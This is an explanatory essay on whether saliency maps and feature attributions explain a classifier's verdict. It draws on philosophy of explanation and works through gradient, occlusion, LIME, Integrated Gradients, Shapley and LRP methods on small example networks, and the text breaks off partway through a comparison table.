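# Can saliency maps and feature attributions explain a model's verdict?

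## What it is to explain a model's verdict

A saliency map is a picture, usually a heatmap, laid over the input of a machine-learning model. Its brighter parts are supposed to have mattered more to the model's output. The map displays a feature attribution, which is a list with one number for each part of the input, such as a pixel, a word, or an entry on a loan form. Researchers in explainable AI (XAI), the field that tries to make opaque models understandable, have devised many methods for calculating such lists, and engineers often use one when they want to know why a model gave a particular output. Whether the list can answer that question depends on how the methods work and on what an explanation is. Philosophers of science have argued about explanation since the 1940s, and their disagreements bear directly on heatmaps.

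### From pixels to a verdict

A classifier might sort photographs into "horse", "cow" and "sheep". It receives a colour photograph as a list of numbers, three for each pixel. The classifier is a neural network, a long calculation done in layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by fixed numbers called weights, adds up the products, applies a simple rule to the sums, such as replacing negative sums with zero, and passes the results to the next layer. The last layer produces one number per class, called a score. A photograph might score 4 for "horse", 2 for "cow" and 1 for "sheep". Many classifiers then turn scores into probabilities by raising the constant *e* to the power of each score and dividing by the total, which here gives roughly 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. The verdict is the class with the highest number, here "horse", which the program prints.

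Other models reach their verdicts in similar ways. A lender's model may calculate one score for each applicant and reject everyone below a threshold. A language model scores every word or word fragment in its vocabulary, then outputs either the one with the highest score or one sampled at random using probabilities computed from the scores.

During training, an optimisation procedure adjusts the model's weights, over many photographs that people have already labelled, until the model's outputs mostly match the labels. This training could be part of the answer when someone asks "Why did the model label this photograph 'horse'?" Räz (2024) points out in *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back* that a question of this form, unless qualified, covers the entire history behind the output. People who use saliency methods take the trained model as given and try to explain only one output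 on one input.

The terms "explanandum" and "explanans" come from Hempel and Oppenheim's *Studies in the Logic of Explanation* (1948). The explanandum is the sentence describing the phenomenon to be explained, not the phenomenon itself, and the explanans is whatever does the explaining. This distinction matters here because more than one sentence describes what happened to the photograph. "The horse score is 4" is a different explanandum from "The verdict is 'horse'", which would stay true if the horse score fell to 3. An attribution concerns a score, so explaining the verdict takes a further step.

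### Explaining a verdict and defending it

In ordinary speech, "why?" can ask for a justification or an explanation. Salmon (1978) says in *Why Ask, "Why?"?* that many why-questions, perhaps most, ask for a justification. If someone asks why one employee got a larger raise than another, a manager may defend the raise by saying that the woman who received it had been earning less than a male colleague in the same kind of job. Salmon thought that mistaking such requests for requests for scientific explanation could cause endless philosophical confusion.

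It is easy to confuse justifying a classifier's verdict with explaining it. The mane and hooves in a picture are good reasons to believe that it shows a horse, but they may have had nothing to do with the model's output of "horse". In *The Explanation Game*, Watson and Floridi retell a case in which the training photographs of horses carried a small watermark, and the classifier labelled pictures "horse" because of the watermark. The watermark explained the verdict on such a photograph but did not justify it, even when the verdict was correct. Mistaken verdicts need explaining just as much, and their explanations cannot show that they were correct.

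*Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations* (2025) argues that opaque models do not meet the conditions for explaining a decision by the decision-maker's reasons. To give such an explanation, a person has to be able to answer normative questions about the decision-maker and has to assume that the decision-maker has recognisable concerns and beliefs. The article recommends treating XAI outputs as something more like causal explanations, partly because talk of reasons could lead users to rely on a model more than they should.

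### Derivations, flagpoles and causes

For Hempel and Oppenheim, an explanation is an argument whose conclusion describes the thing to be explained. For example, when a mercury thermometer is plunged into hot water, the mercury drops briefly and then climbs. The premises that explain this include particular conditions (a glass tube partly full of mercury, the hot water) and general laws about how glass and mercury expand and how slowly glass conducts heat. The glass warms first and widens, so the column sinks. Then the heat reaches the mercury, which expands far more than the glass, so the column rises. Hempel and Oppenheim required that the conclusion follow logically from the premises, that the derivation need the laws, that the premises be testable by observation or experiment, and that the premises be true. Philosophers call this the deductive-nomological model, where "nomological" means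 roughly "lawful".

A classifier fits this model of explanation perhaps too easily. If the pixel values are the conditions and the network's formula is the law, the scores follow by arithmetic, though "law" is a generous term for a formula that holds of only one program. Watson and Floridi imagine an explanation of this kind. Alice wants to know why a network labelled a photograph "cat", and Bob writes out the complete formula, which has about a hundred layers with a million parameters each. His answer is correct, but Alice can only use it to work out by hand the label she already had.

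Short answers have the opposite problem. People say that a car overturned because a tyre blew out, but Hempel and Oppenheim objected that nobody could have predicted the accident from that information alone, since it leaves out the laws and most of the conditions. Similarly, a heatmap with a bright patch over the watermark picks out a condition but gives no rule that leads from it to "horse". Hempel and Oppenheim did allow for incomplete explanations that someone could fill in, such as saying that a lump of sugar disappeared "because" it was put in hot tea. A network's weights contain the missing rule in full, but it is very hard to read there.

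Hempel and Oppenheim held that explanation and prediction share one logical form and differ only in whether the outcome is already known. The best-known counterexamples to their view concern this claim, and Salmon collected several of them in *Four Decades of Scientific Explanation*. Suppose it is a law that a storm follows whenever a barometer's reading drops sharply. From this law and a sharp drop today, one can derive the storm and so predict it. But the drop does not explain the storm, because the state of the atmosphere causes both. Similarly, an engineer could train a small network to imitate the animal classifier and use it to predict the classifier's verdicts very accurately. But the sums inside the imitation played no part in making the original print "horse".

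The example that did most to change minds is the philosopher Sylvain Bromberger's flagpole. A pole of height *h* stands on level ground with the sun at an angle θ above the horizon. Light travels in straight lines, so the shadow has length *s* = *h* / tan θ. With the sun about 27 degrees up, a 10-metre pole casts a shadow of about 20 metres, and the derivation seems to explain why the shadow is that long. The same law also lets us derive the pole's height from the shadow's length, since *h* = *s* tan θ. This derivation is equally valid, but hardly anyone would accept it as an explanation of the pole's height. Salmon attributed the difference to causation, since the pole causes the shadow and not the other way round.

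A derivation can also include irrelevant premises. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* gives the example of table salt that someone has hexed. All hexed salt dissolves in water, so this hexed sample will dissolve, but the hex has nothing to do with it. A list of features that includes irrelevant ones would be defective for the same reason, even if those features reliably accompany the verdict.

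Cases like these persuaded many philosophers that an explanation has to cite causes, or at least whatever made a difference to the outcome. Others, such as Michael Friedman and Philip Kitcher, stayed closer to Hempel and looked for what his account lacked in the way good explanations unify many phenomena. More causal accounts followed, and *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* (2023), a companion entry in the same encyclopedia, covers those that appeared after about 1990.

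### The model and the world

If causes explain, it matters which causes we cite. Buijsman (2022), in *Defining Explanation and Explanatory Depth in XAI*, reverses the flagpole example. Suppose a program calculates the height of the pole from the length of its shadow and the angle of the sun. It outputs 10 metres because the shadow measured 20. The shadow's length can't explain the pole's actual height, but it does explain the program's output, since the program calculates the height from it. Image classifiers reverse the natural order in the same way. The horse caused the pattern of pixels in the photograph, but in the classifier the pixels cause the label.

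Explaining a model's verdict is a different task from explaining what the verdict is about, but "explainable AI" (XAI) covers both. In *Put it to the Test*, Boge and Mosig (2025) distinguish a narrow sense of XAI, which aims to explain the model and its outputs, from a broad sense, which also aims to explain the patterns in the data that the model exploits and the real-world processes behind those patterns. Some methods serve both purposes. LIME, for example, fits a simple model to a complicated one in the neighbourhood of a single input. If the input is an image, LIME can return it with all but the most important pixels blacked out. This may help a user understand one output, or give a scientist who trusts the model's predictions a clue to what is going on in the data.

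Other methods serve only one of these purposes. When particle physicists removed the information about certain physical quantities from a network's data, its performance collapsed. This showed that the network had been using that information, but not how. A model can also succeed without explaining its subject. AlphaFold2 predicts the shape a protein's chain of amino acids folds into, but Boge and Mosig note that it does not provide a mechanism to explain why proteins fold as they do.

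The question about the horse photograph is narrow in this sense, which makes it easier in some respects than most questions in science. Watson and Floridi observe that only a fitted model's inputs influence its output, that the same input generally yields the same output, and that anyone with access can test a new input quickly and cheaply. Biologists studying a cell seldom have these advantages. But researchers don't always have access to the model. Courts in several US states have used COMPAS, a proprietary program, to predict whether offenders will reoffend. Outside researchers had to reconstruct its workings from data, and studies of the same dataset reached different conclusions about whether it relied on race.

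### Faithfulness and plausibility

Hempel and Oppenheim's last requirement was that the explanans be true, not just well supported by the available evidence. An explanation of a model's verdict must therefore be true of the model. Researchers call the corresponding property faithfulness. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines an explanation as faithful to the degree that it accurately reflects how the model arrived at its output, and plausible to the degree that people find it convincing. Schuster and Boge (2025) treat faithfulness as a necessary condition for trusting an explanation.

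An explanation can have either plausibility or faithfulness without the other. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that shades the words of a text to explain a model's outputs. It shades a few random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when the model is wrong. Users soon find the explanations of correct outputs more convincing, trust the model more in just those cases, and do better at their task. The shading is useful and often plausible, but by design it has no connection with how the model arrived at its outputs. In the watermark example, a heatmap that highlighted the corner of the photograph and not the horse could be entirely faithful, yet a viewer who expected it to highlight the mane might well conclude that the heatmap was broken.

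For this reason Jacovi and Goldberg reject human judgement as a test of faithfulness. People who understood the model well enough to assess an explanation would not have needed one. They worry in particular about a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing explanation, and assumes the explanation describes how the model actually works. They also doubt that any method will prove perfectly faithful, because an explanation loses information by simplifying, and they would rather ask whether a method is faithful enough for a given model, task or kind of input. But they concede that the field has no agreed definition of the "reasoning process" that an explanation should match.

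Even a faithful attribution might report something true about a model without explaining why the model reached its verdict. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the gap between description and explanation with a bird guide, in which an entry can be accurate in every detail and still explain nothing about the species.

### The dispute over attributions

Philosophers disagree about how wide that gap is. Buijsman denies that saliency maps explain verdicts, because they show which pixels are relevant but not why. He still thinks they are valuable for catching faults, such as when a classifier's verdict about a tank depended on the sky. Watson and Floridi are more hopeful. They expect a user who asks a model enough what-if questions, with the right help, to arrive at a real causal explanation of its output. They count methods that weight the input features among the tools for checking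 that a model has not relied on something like the watermark. Boge and Mosig hold a view between these two. They think the outputs of XAI methods are not typically explanations but can help people find explanations, which then need testing like any others in science. Hempel and Oppenheim had allowed for something similar, since they thought an incomplete explanation, even one too thin to predict anything, could still show researchers where to look next.

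## What saliency methods calculate

Common attribution methods measure different things. To compare them, we write f for the formula that produces the score, x₁, x₂ and so on for the input's features, and φ₁, φ₂ and so on for the numbers a method assigns to those features. For the horse photograph, f would usually be the horse score, though a researcher can also use the horse score minus the cow score.

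Many of the methods need a baseline, a reference input that represents the absence of the features, such as an all-black image. Some are complete, meaning that the numbers they assign to the features add up to the model's score for the input minus its score for the baseline. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* that infinitely many lists of numbers can add up to the same total, so researchers add further requirements, called axioms.

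### Slopes

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, made saliency maps from the gradient, which is the slope of the score in each feature:

φᵢ = ∂f/∂xᵢ

The gradient for feature i is the rate at which the score would change if feature i alone changed very slightly. Simonyan and his co-authors took the absolute value of each gradient and, for a colour pixel, kept the largest of its three values. A small colour change at a bright pixel on their map would therefore change the horse score a lot. The gradient needs no baseline and is not complete.

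An input with a steep slope can contribute less to the output than one with a shallow slope. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with an investor whose capital in ten years will be 1.05x₁ + 10x₂. She has put $100,000 into the first investment (x₁) and $1,000 into the second (x₂). The slopes are 1.05 and 10, so her next dollar should go into the second. But the first investment supplies $105,000 of the final $115,000.

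Multiplying each slope by the feature's value gives these contributions directly, and researchers call the result gradient times input:

φᵢ = xᵢ × ∂f/∂xᵢ

For a curved formula, the product estimates how far the score would fall if feature i went to zero, assuming the slope stays constant. Zero is therefore the baseline, although the user never chooses it. The method is complete for linear formulas and for networks that use only ReLUs, which replace negative sums with zero, and have no biases, the constants that most networks add to their sums. It is not complete in general.

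The assumption of a steady slope can fail badly. The survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) gives the example f(x) = 1 − e^(−5x). As x goes from 0 to 1, the score rises from 0 to about 0.993 but levels off along the way, so the slope at x = 1 is only about 0.034. Both methods therefore give the feature almost no importance, even though it produced almost the entire score.

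Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) introduced in *Grad-CAM*, also uses slopes but takes them deep inside an image classifier. It works on convolutional networks, whose layers contain banks of pattern detectors. Detector k produces a grid of numbers, Aₖ, for how strongly its pattern appears at each place in the image. Grad-CAM averages the slope of the class score over the Z cells of that grid, which gives the detector a weight αₖ. It then adds up the weighted grids and replaces negative totals with zero:

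αₖ = (1/Z) × Σ ∂f/∂Aₖ(cell), summed over all cells

map(cell) = max(0, Σₖ αₖ × Aₖ(cell))

The map shows where in the image the detectors that raise the horse score respond most strongly. It needs no baseline, does not satisfy completeness, and is coarse. In two networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used, the last convolutional grid had 14 by 14 cells, which software stretched over the whole picture. For a picture of a cat and a dog, the "tiger cat" map highlighted the cat and not the dog, but it could not show whether the stripes mattered.

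### Removing parts of the input

Occlusion replaces part of the input and records how far the score falls:

φₚ = f(x) − f(x with part p replaced)

*Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) applied occlusion to image classifiers by covering parts of the picture. The replacement, often a grey square or zeros, serves as the baseline. Occlusion is not complete, because the drops from removing features one at a time need not add up to the drop from removing them all. The map also depends on the size of the square. When Ancona and colleagues covered one photograph with squares of different sizes, only the larger squares produced maps that centred on the main subject. They suggest that when many pixels carry the same evidence, losing one may hardly change the score, while losing several together lowers it.

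LIME removes many parts at once. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, first divide the input into pieces that a person can recognise, such as words or patches of similar pixels. They make many altered copies by deleting words or greying out patches at random, and run the model on each. Then they fit a simple linear formula to the resulting scores:

g(z) = φ₀ + φ₁z₁ + φ₂z₂ + …

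Here zᵢ is 1 if piece i is present and 0 if it is missing. The fit minimises the sum of π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))² over the copies, where the weight π(z) is larger for copies closer to the original. Ribeiro and colleagues also limit how many pieces can have a nonzero number, so that people can read the result. A piece's number is roughly its average effect on the score among altered copies of this input.

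One of Ribeiro and colleagues' classifiers sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on posts outside its training set. LIME gave high numbers to words such as "Posting" and "Host". "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, 99% of them in "Atheism". But LIME can only show the influence of the pieces it divides an input into, such as words or image patches. They note that if a model labels photographs "retro" because of their sepia tint, no list of present and absent patches can express that.

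LIME's baseline is whatever replaces a missing piece of the input. Lundberg and Lee (2017) showed in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* that LIME's usual settings do not guarantee completeness, since the fitted formula may not match the model's score even on the original input.

### Dividing up the whole score

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, designed Integrated Gradients to be complete. The user chooses a baseline x′, and the method moves in a straight line from the baseline to the input, averaging each feature's slope along the way. It then multiplies the average by the distance that the feature has travelled:

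φᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ(x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

The variable α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. During each tiny step, the score changes by the sum of each feature's slope times its movement. These changes add up to the whole change in the score, f(x) − f(x′), which is why the method is complete. In practice, a program samples 20 to 300 points on the line. For f(x) = 1 − e^(−5x), the average slope between 0 and 1 is 0.993, so the feature now receives the full change in the score.

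Each feature's number is thus its share of the change in score from this baseline to this input, and a different baseline can give a different share. Sarpong and Commey give the example of f = x₁x₂ at the input (1, 1). From the baseline (0, 0), each feature gets 0.5. From (1, 0), only x₂ changes, so x₁ gets 0 and x₂ gets 1. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that has no signal and scores near zero, such as a black image. But the factor (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) is then zero for every black pixel, so a pure black mane would get zero, however much the classifier relied on it. Sarpong and Commey also cite tests in which replacing a zero baseline with an average input reversed the sign of most features' numbers.

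The case for Integrated Gradients rests on axioms. For example, two networks that give the same output for every input should get the same attributions, however their layers are arranged, and interchangeable features with equal values should get equal attributions. Sundararajan and colleagues argued that Integrated Gradients was the only method of its kind to satisfy a set of such axioms. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) notes that other researchers found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and proves four replacements. Each singles out Integrated Gradients only within a specified class of methods.

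Shapley values come from a 1953 result by Lloyd Shapley about dividing a team's winnings among its members. To apply the idea to a model, start with every feature absent and add the features one at a time. Each addition changes the score. Do this for every possible order, and average the changes that feature i makes:

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! × (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

The sum runs over every set S of the other features, d is the total number of features, and v(S) is the score when only the features in S are present. The fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. Shapley values are complete, because the changes in any single order add up to the whole difference. Exact values take a lot of computation, since twenty features have more than a million subsets, so programs normally estimate them from samples. Lundberg and Lee found that a fit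 like LIME's produces exact Shapley values if it uses a particular set of weights and includes every combination of features.

Lundberg and Lee's version, SHAP, starts from the model's average output, so its baseline is a population of inputs instead of a single one. This leaves open how to treat a feature as "absent". Suppose a lender's applicants from one postcode tend to have high incomes. To leave out an applicant's income, one could substitute incomes drawn from all applicants or only from those in the same postcode. Drawing from all applicants can create unrealistic combinations of income and postcode, while drawing from the same postcode mixes what the model does with how the features are related in the data. The two methods give the same values when the features are independent but can differ widely otherwise.

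Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) proposed in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, divides the score by working backwards through the network. The output unit begins with the entire score as its "relevance". Each unit j then passes its relevance Rⱼ to the units that feed it, in proportion to what each added to j's sum:

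Rᵢ = Σⱼ [xᵢwᵢⱼ / (Σₖ xₖwₖⱼ + bⱼ)] × Rⱼ

Here xᵢ is the value of unit i, wᵢⱼ is the weight on its connection to j, and bⱼ is j's bias. If two units contribute 3 and 1 to a sum of 4, and j has relevance 2, they receive 1.5 and 0.5. According to *Relevance Propagation as Entropic Optimal Transport on Filippov Neural Networks* (Gibaru and Nyiri, 2026), LRP measures how the inputs share the output, not how the output would respond if they changed. But the two can coincide, as *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) showed that LRP reduces to gradient times input in networks built from straight-line pieces, such as ReLUs.

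LRP doesn't require the user to choose a baseline, but it implicitly uses zero as one. Its completeness depends on how it treats the biases. Under the rule above, they take a share of the relevance, so the inputs' shares alone may not add up to the score. Other versions give the biases nothing, but then two networks that calculate the same function can get different attributions. Sundararajan and colleagues describe two networks that, for inputs of zero or more, both calculate max(0, x₁ − 1 − x₂). At (3, 1) both score 1. One network subtracts the 1 in its final sum, so LRP divides the score in the ratio 3 to −1 and gives (1.5, −0.5). The other subtracts it from x₁ in an earlier layer, so the ratio is 2 to −1 and the result is (2, −1). *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017) presents DeepLIFT, which works backwards in a similar way but divides up differences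 from a chosen baseline, so it can assign a share to a feature even where the gradient is zero.

### Methods for language models

A language model turns each token, a word or word fragment, into a list of numbers called an embedding. The slope-based methods give a number for every entry in that list, and researchers add these up to get one number per token. The score being explained is typically the probability of a single output token, so a reply of 200 tokens needs 200 attributions. Sundararajan and colleagues applied Integrated Gradients to a translation system this way and found that the English "morning" received most of the attribution for the German output "Morgen".

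Most current language models are transformers. Their attention layers calculate weights that control how much information each token takes from the others. Sarpong and Commey cite work in which very different attention weights left the predictions almost unchanged, which is a reason not to treat the weights themselves as an attribution. Their survey names two methods as standard for transformers. Attention rollout averages each layer's table of weights with a table in which every token attends only to itself, then multiplies the averaged tables from all the layers together. It never uses the score, so every candidate for the next word gets the same map. The other method, a version of LRP, passes the score back through the attention layers and keeps the total constant at each layer.

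The survey mostly covers work published up to the end of 2024, so it is better evidence of what researchers had available at the start of 2025 than of what they have used most since. Work on relevance propagation has continued. Gibaru and Nyiri's theory, from November 2026, covers mixture-of-experts networks, which send each token to only a few of many subnetworks. Several recent language models use this design, but Gibaru and Nyiri's experiments were on image classifiers. LIME and sampled Shapley values need only the model's scores, so they can be used when a company keeps its model's weights private but reveals its probabilities. Other researchers attribute a language model's output to components inside the network rather than to the words of the prompt.

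### Three small networks

The three example networks are small enough to work through by hand. Each takes two inputs between 0 and 1, which might measure two warning signs about a card payment. It gives the verdict "flag" when its score is at least 0.5.

A = min(1, x₁ + x₂)

B = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)

C = x₁ + (1 − x₁)x₂

A adds the two signs and stops at 1. B counts only the part of the sum above 1. C takes the whole of x₁ and then adds x₂ in proportion to the room that x₁ has left. Their scores at five inputs are:

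| Input (x₁, x₂) | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (0.25, 0.25) | 0.5 | 0 | 0.4375 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The verdict to explain is "flag" at (1, 1), and the baseline is (0, 0). All three scores rise from 0 to 1, so a complete attribution must add up to 1.

The gradient measures how the score responds to a tiny change in each input, here starting from (1, 1). In A the inputs sum to 2, well above the cap, so the score does not change and the gradient is (0, 0). In B the score changes one for one with each input, so the gradient is (1, 1). In C the slope in x₁ is 1 − x₂ = 0 and the slope in x₂ is 1 − x₁ = 0, so the gradient is (0, 0). Gradient times input gives the same values as the gradient because both inputs equal 1.

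Occlusion sets one input to 0 at a time and measures the drop in the score. The scores of A and C stay at 1 whichever input is set to 0, so each drop is 1 − 1 = 0. B's score falls to 0 in both cases, so each drop is 1 − 0 = 1. The pairs for A, B and C are again (0, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 0).

Integrated Gradients multiplies the change in each input by the average slope along the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), where both inputs equal α. On this line A is min(1, 2α), so its slope in each input is 1 until α reaches 0.5 and 0 afterwards, which averages 0.5. B's slopes are 0 in the first half and 1 in the second, which also average 0.5. C's slopes are both 1 − α, which falls steadily from 1 to 0 and averages 0.5. Each input changes by 1, so all three networks get attributions of (0.5, 0.5).

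Shapley values average each input's contribution over the two orders in which the inputs can be added. In A and C, the first input added raises the score from 0 to 1 and the second adds nothing. In B, only the second raises the score, again from 0 to 1. Each input comes first in one order and second in the other, so its Shapley value is (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5 in every network.

LIME's numbers depend on its weights. Suppose it uses each of the four on/off combinations once and halves the weight for every missing input, so the weights are 1 for (1, 1), 1/2 for (1, 0) and (0, 1), and 1/4 for (0, 0). The best-fitting formula is 4/9 + z₁/3 + z₂/3 for A and C, and −4/9 + 2z₁/3 + 2z₂/3 for B. The coefficients of z₁ and z₂ add up to 2/3 for A and C, and to 4/3 for B, so neither attribution is complete.

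When A is written as 1 − max(0, 1 − x₁ − x₂), its ReLU outputs 0 at (1, 1), so LRP assigns the entire score to the constant 1 and none to the inputs. B's sum at that point is 1 + 1 − 1, so LRP assigns 1 to each input and −1 to the bias. C multiplies its inputs, which LRP's basic rule does not cover. Grad-CAM does not apply to A, B or C because they have no convolutional layers.

| Method | A | B | C |
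|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (0, 0) | (1, 1) | (0, 0) |
| Gradient times input | (0, 0) | (1, 1) | (0, 0) |
| Occlusion | (0, 0) | (1, 1) | (0, 0) |
| LRP, with biases taking a share | (0, 0) | (1, 1) | needs an extra rule |
| LIME, with the weights above | (1/3, 1/3) | (2/3, 2/3) | (1/3, 1/3) |
| Integrated Gradients | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| Shapley values | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) |

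The methods give different results for A, but all are correct. The gradient is the slope at (1, 1), and Integrated Gradients averages the slope along the path from (0, 0). No pair of numbers could match the effects of all three possible removals. Removing either input alone doesn't change A's output, but removing both lowers it by 1, so the pair would have to be two zeros that add up to 1. Ancona and colleagues proved a general version of this: the methods they compared can match the effect of removing every possible set of features only if the model behaves linearly. Even the two complete methods in the table can give different results. For min(x₁, x₂) at (1, 3) with a baseline of (0, 0), Sundararajan and colleagues show that Integrated Gradients gives (1, 0) and Shapley values give (0.5, 0.5).

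Networks that behave differently can also get the same attribution. A flags a payment that shows either sign in full, while B does not if only one is present. Integrated Gradients and Shapley values still give both networks (0.5, 0.5), because the two numbers must add up to 1 and the inputs are interchangeable. Every method that applies to both A and C gives them the same pair of numbers, even though A flags the payment at (0.25, 0.25) and C does not.

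## Whether an attribution says what would have changed the verdict

At (1, 1), Integrated Gradients and Shapley values give networks A and B the same attribution. If the first warning sign had been 0.4 instead of 1, A would still have flagged the payment, but B would not. Someone who knew only the attribution could not tell which network would change its verdict. According to one influential theory, explaining an outcome largely means being able to answer what-if questions like this one.

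### Woodward's conditions

The theory comes from the philosopher James Woodward (1997), who described explanation as tracing patterns of counterfactual dependence, or working out how an outcome would have differed if other things had been different. He held that explanatory relations must support interventions and must stay the same while various other things change. An intervention changes a variable in a way that can affect the outcome only through that variable. For example, lengthening a flagpole lengthens its shadow, so the pole's length helps explain the shadow's. Pushing a barometer's needle down by hand doesn't cause a storm, so the reading doesn't explain the storm.

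Woodward set out his conditions in full in 2003, and Buijsman quotes them. The explanandum is that some variable Y has the value y. The explanans has two parts. One is a generalisation G that relates changes in another variable, X, to changes in Y. The other is the statement that X actually has the value x. X can also stand for a whole list of variables. The explanans explains the explanandum, at least minimally, if and only if:

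1. the explanans and the explanandum are true, or approximately so;
2. according to G, Y takes the value y when an intervention sets X to x;
3. some intervention would change X to a different value x′, and G correctly gives the different value y′ that Y would then take.

We can easily find an explanation of B's verdict that meets these conditions. Let G be the rule that B flags a payment when x₁ + x₂ is at least 1.5. The actual inputs add up to 2, so the rule gives "flag". Lowering x₁ to 0.4 reduces the sum to 1.4, and the rule correctly gives "no flag". For A, the rule is that A flags a payment when x₁ + x₂ is at least 0.5. Changing only one input can't flip A's verdict at (1, 1), because the other input still contributes 1. The intervention in the third condition therefore has to lower both inputs, for example to (0.2, 0.2).

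Changing a number in a network's input is an intervention on that input, though whether a calculation counts as a causal system is a separate issue. Watson and Floridi restate Woodward's conditions so that they apply to machine-learning models, and build them into a game. Alice wants to understand an output, and Bob builds a simplified version of the model for her. She asks him what the output would be if a feature had a particular value, and continues until she can answer such questions herself. Watson and Floridi score the explanation by the errors in Bob's simplified model, the errors in Alice's own predictions, and how much the explanation helps her make a decision.

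Woodward's conditions do not cover the last two. Bob's complete formula for the cat classifier meets all three conditions, even though Alice can't follow it.

An explanation can also be accurate and simple but leave out what matters. Watson and Floridi imagine a bank that lends only to applicants who are white or wealthy. It tells Alice, a poor black woman, that it refused her because of her finances. This is true, because she would have got the loan if she had been wealthy. But she would also have got it if she had been white. A rule that mentions only wealth is as accurate as one that mentions only race, since each gives the wrong result for one of the four kinds of applicant. But only the rule about race gives Alice grounds to sue.

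### Buijsman's argument

Buijsman uses Woodward's conditions to argue that saliency maps do not explain verdicts. His argument has two premises:

- To explain an output, one must give a generalisation that covers the actual input and at least one input with a different output.
- A saliency map shows which parts of the input are relevant, but not how the output depends on them, so it contains no such generalisation.

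If both are true, a map alone does not explain a verdict.

He supports the first premise with the example of a baseball that breaks a window. He thinks "If the ball had been slower, the window would not have broken" works as an explanation only because it suggests a rule, that glass breaks when something hits it above a certain speed. "If the Earth had been much more massive, the window would not have broken" is also true, because stronger gravity would have pulled the ball to the ground before it reached the window. But a listener learns very little from it until someone supplies the physics.

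Buijsman also cites an experiment with a system that advised on insulin doses. Some participants saw two counterfactual cases for each piece of advice. They were no better than participants without explanations at identifying the factor behind the advice or at predicting what the system would do. Participants who saw a rule were better at identifying the factor, but not at predicting. The experimenters suspected that their rules were too narrow, since each applied to a single decision. The experiment only partly supports the premise.

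One can also accept Woodward's account of explanation without rejecting all others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that theories based on interventions can allow for non-causal explanations. A map that fails Woodward's conditions might still explain in some other way, but its defenders would have to say how.

A photograph of a dragonfly resting on a yellow shovel illustrates the second premise. An image classifier labelled it "banana", but labelled the same picture correctly when the shovel was red or blue. If a saliency map of the original highlighted the shovel, a viewer would learn that the shovel mattered, but not whether its colour, shape or texture did, and so could not predict what would happen with a red one. Buijsman suggests that the classifier labels the picture "banana" because the image is mostly yellow. This is a better explanation than a list of yellow pixels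 because it also covers pictures in which other pixels are yellow. He offers it only as plausible, but anyone with access to the classifier could test it on other yellow pictures.

Highlighted text has the same problem. Jacovi, Bastings and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior*, discuss a restaurant review that reads "Best Mexican I've ever had!" A classifier calls it positive, and an attribution method highlights "Mexican". The reader learns that changing this word could change the verdict, but not which changes would do so. The relevant comparison is with "Indian" if the classifier treats the word as a nationality, or with "fish" if it treats the word as a kind of food. A reader who assumes the wrong comparison will make wrong predictions about other reviews.

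Jacovi and colleagues use a different standard: an explanation succeeds if the user's understanding of the model stays consistent with further observations. But they make a similar complaint, that a highlighted region leaves out both the alternative and what the region represents inside the model.

Buijsman's standard also excludes some methods that produce rules. LORE, for example, might output that a lender's model refuses a clerk under 26 who has no car and an income of 800, and that it would approve the clerk if the income were above 900. No rule covers incomes between 800 and 900, and none covers both the actual case and the alternative. Buijsman thinks LORE comes close to meeting the standard, and that a user might be able to reconstruct the missing rule.

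Without a rule, a map can still help catch faults, as in his example of the tank and the sky, but it is easy to misread. According to *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2026), many popular methods give importance to "suppressor" variables, which have no statistical association with what the model predicts. For example, if one microphone records a voice plus a hum and a second records only the hum, a model can recover the voice by subtracting the second recording from the first. The hum is unrelated to the voice, but the second microphone correctly gets a large attribution, because changing its recording would change the output. An engineer who took that attribution as a sign of a fault would be mistaken.

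### Attributions as local rules

A defender of attributions can deny the second premise. A gradient describes how the output depends on the input, at least for small changes. LIME goes further and fits an entire formula. Watson and Floridi treat LIME and SHAP as methods that limit Bob to linear formulas.

We can test this reply on the small networks. For the gradient, we start from the score of 1 at (1, 1) and add each slope times the change in its input. For LIME, we use the formulas fitted earlier, 4/9 + z₁/3 + z₂/3 for A and −4/9 + 2z₁/3 + 2z₂/3 for B, but let z stand for the strength of a sign instead of its presence or absence, which stretches the method a little. *To trust or not to trust an explanation* (Amparore, Perotti and Bajardi, 2021) turns Shapley values into a formula by dividing each value by the feature's distance from its baseline to get a slope. Here that gives 0.5x₁ +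 0.5x₂ for both networks.

| Change from (1, 1) | Gradient | LIME | Shapley values | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B, with x₁ lowered to 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.49 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
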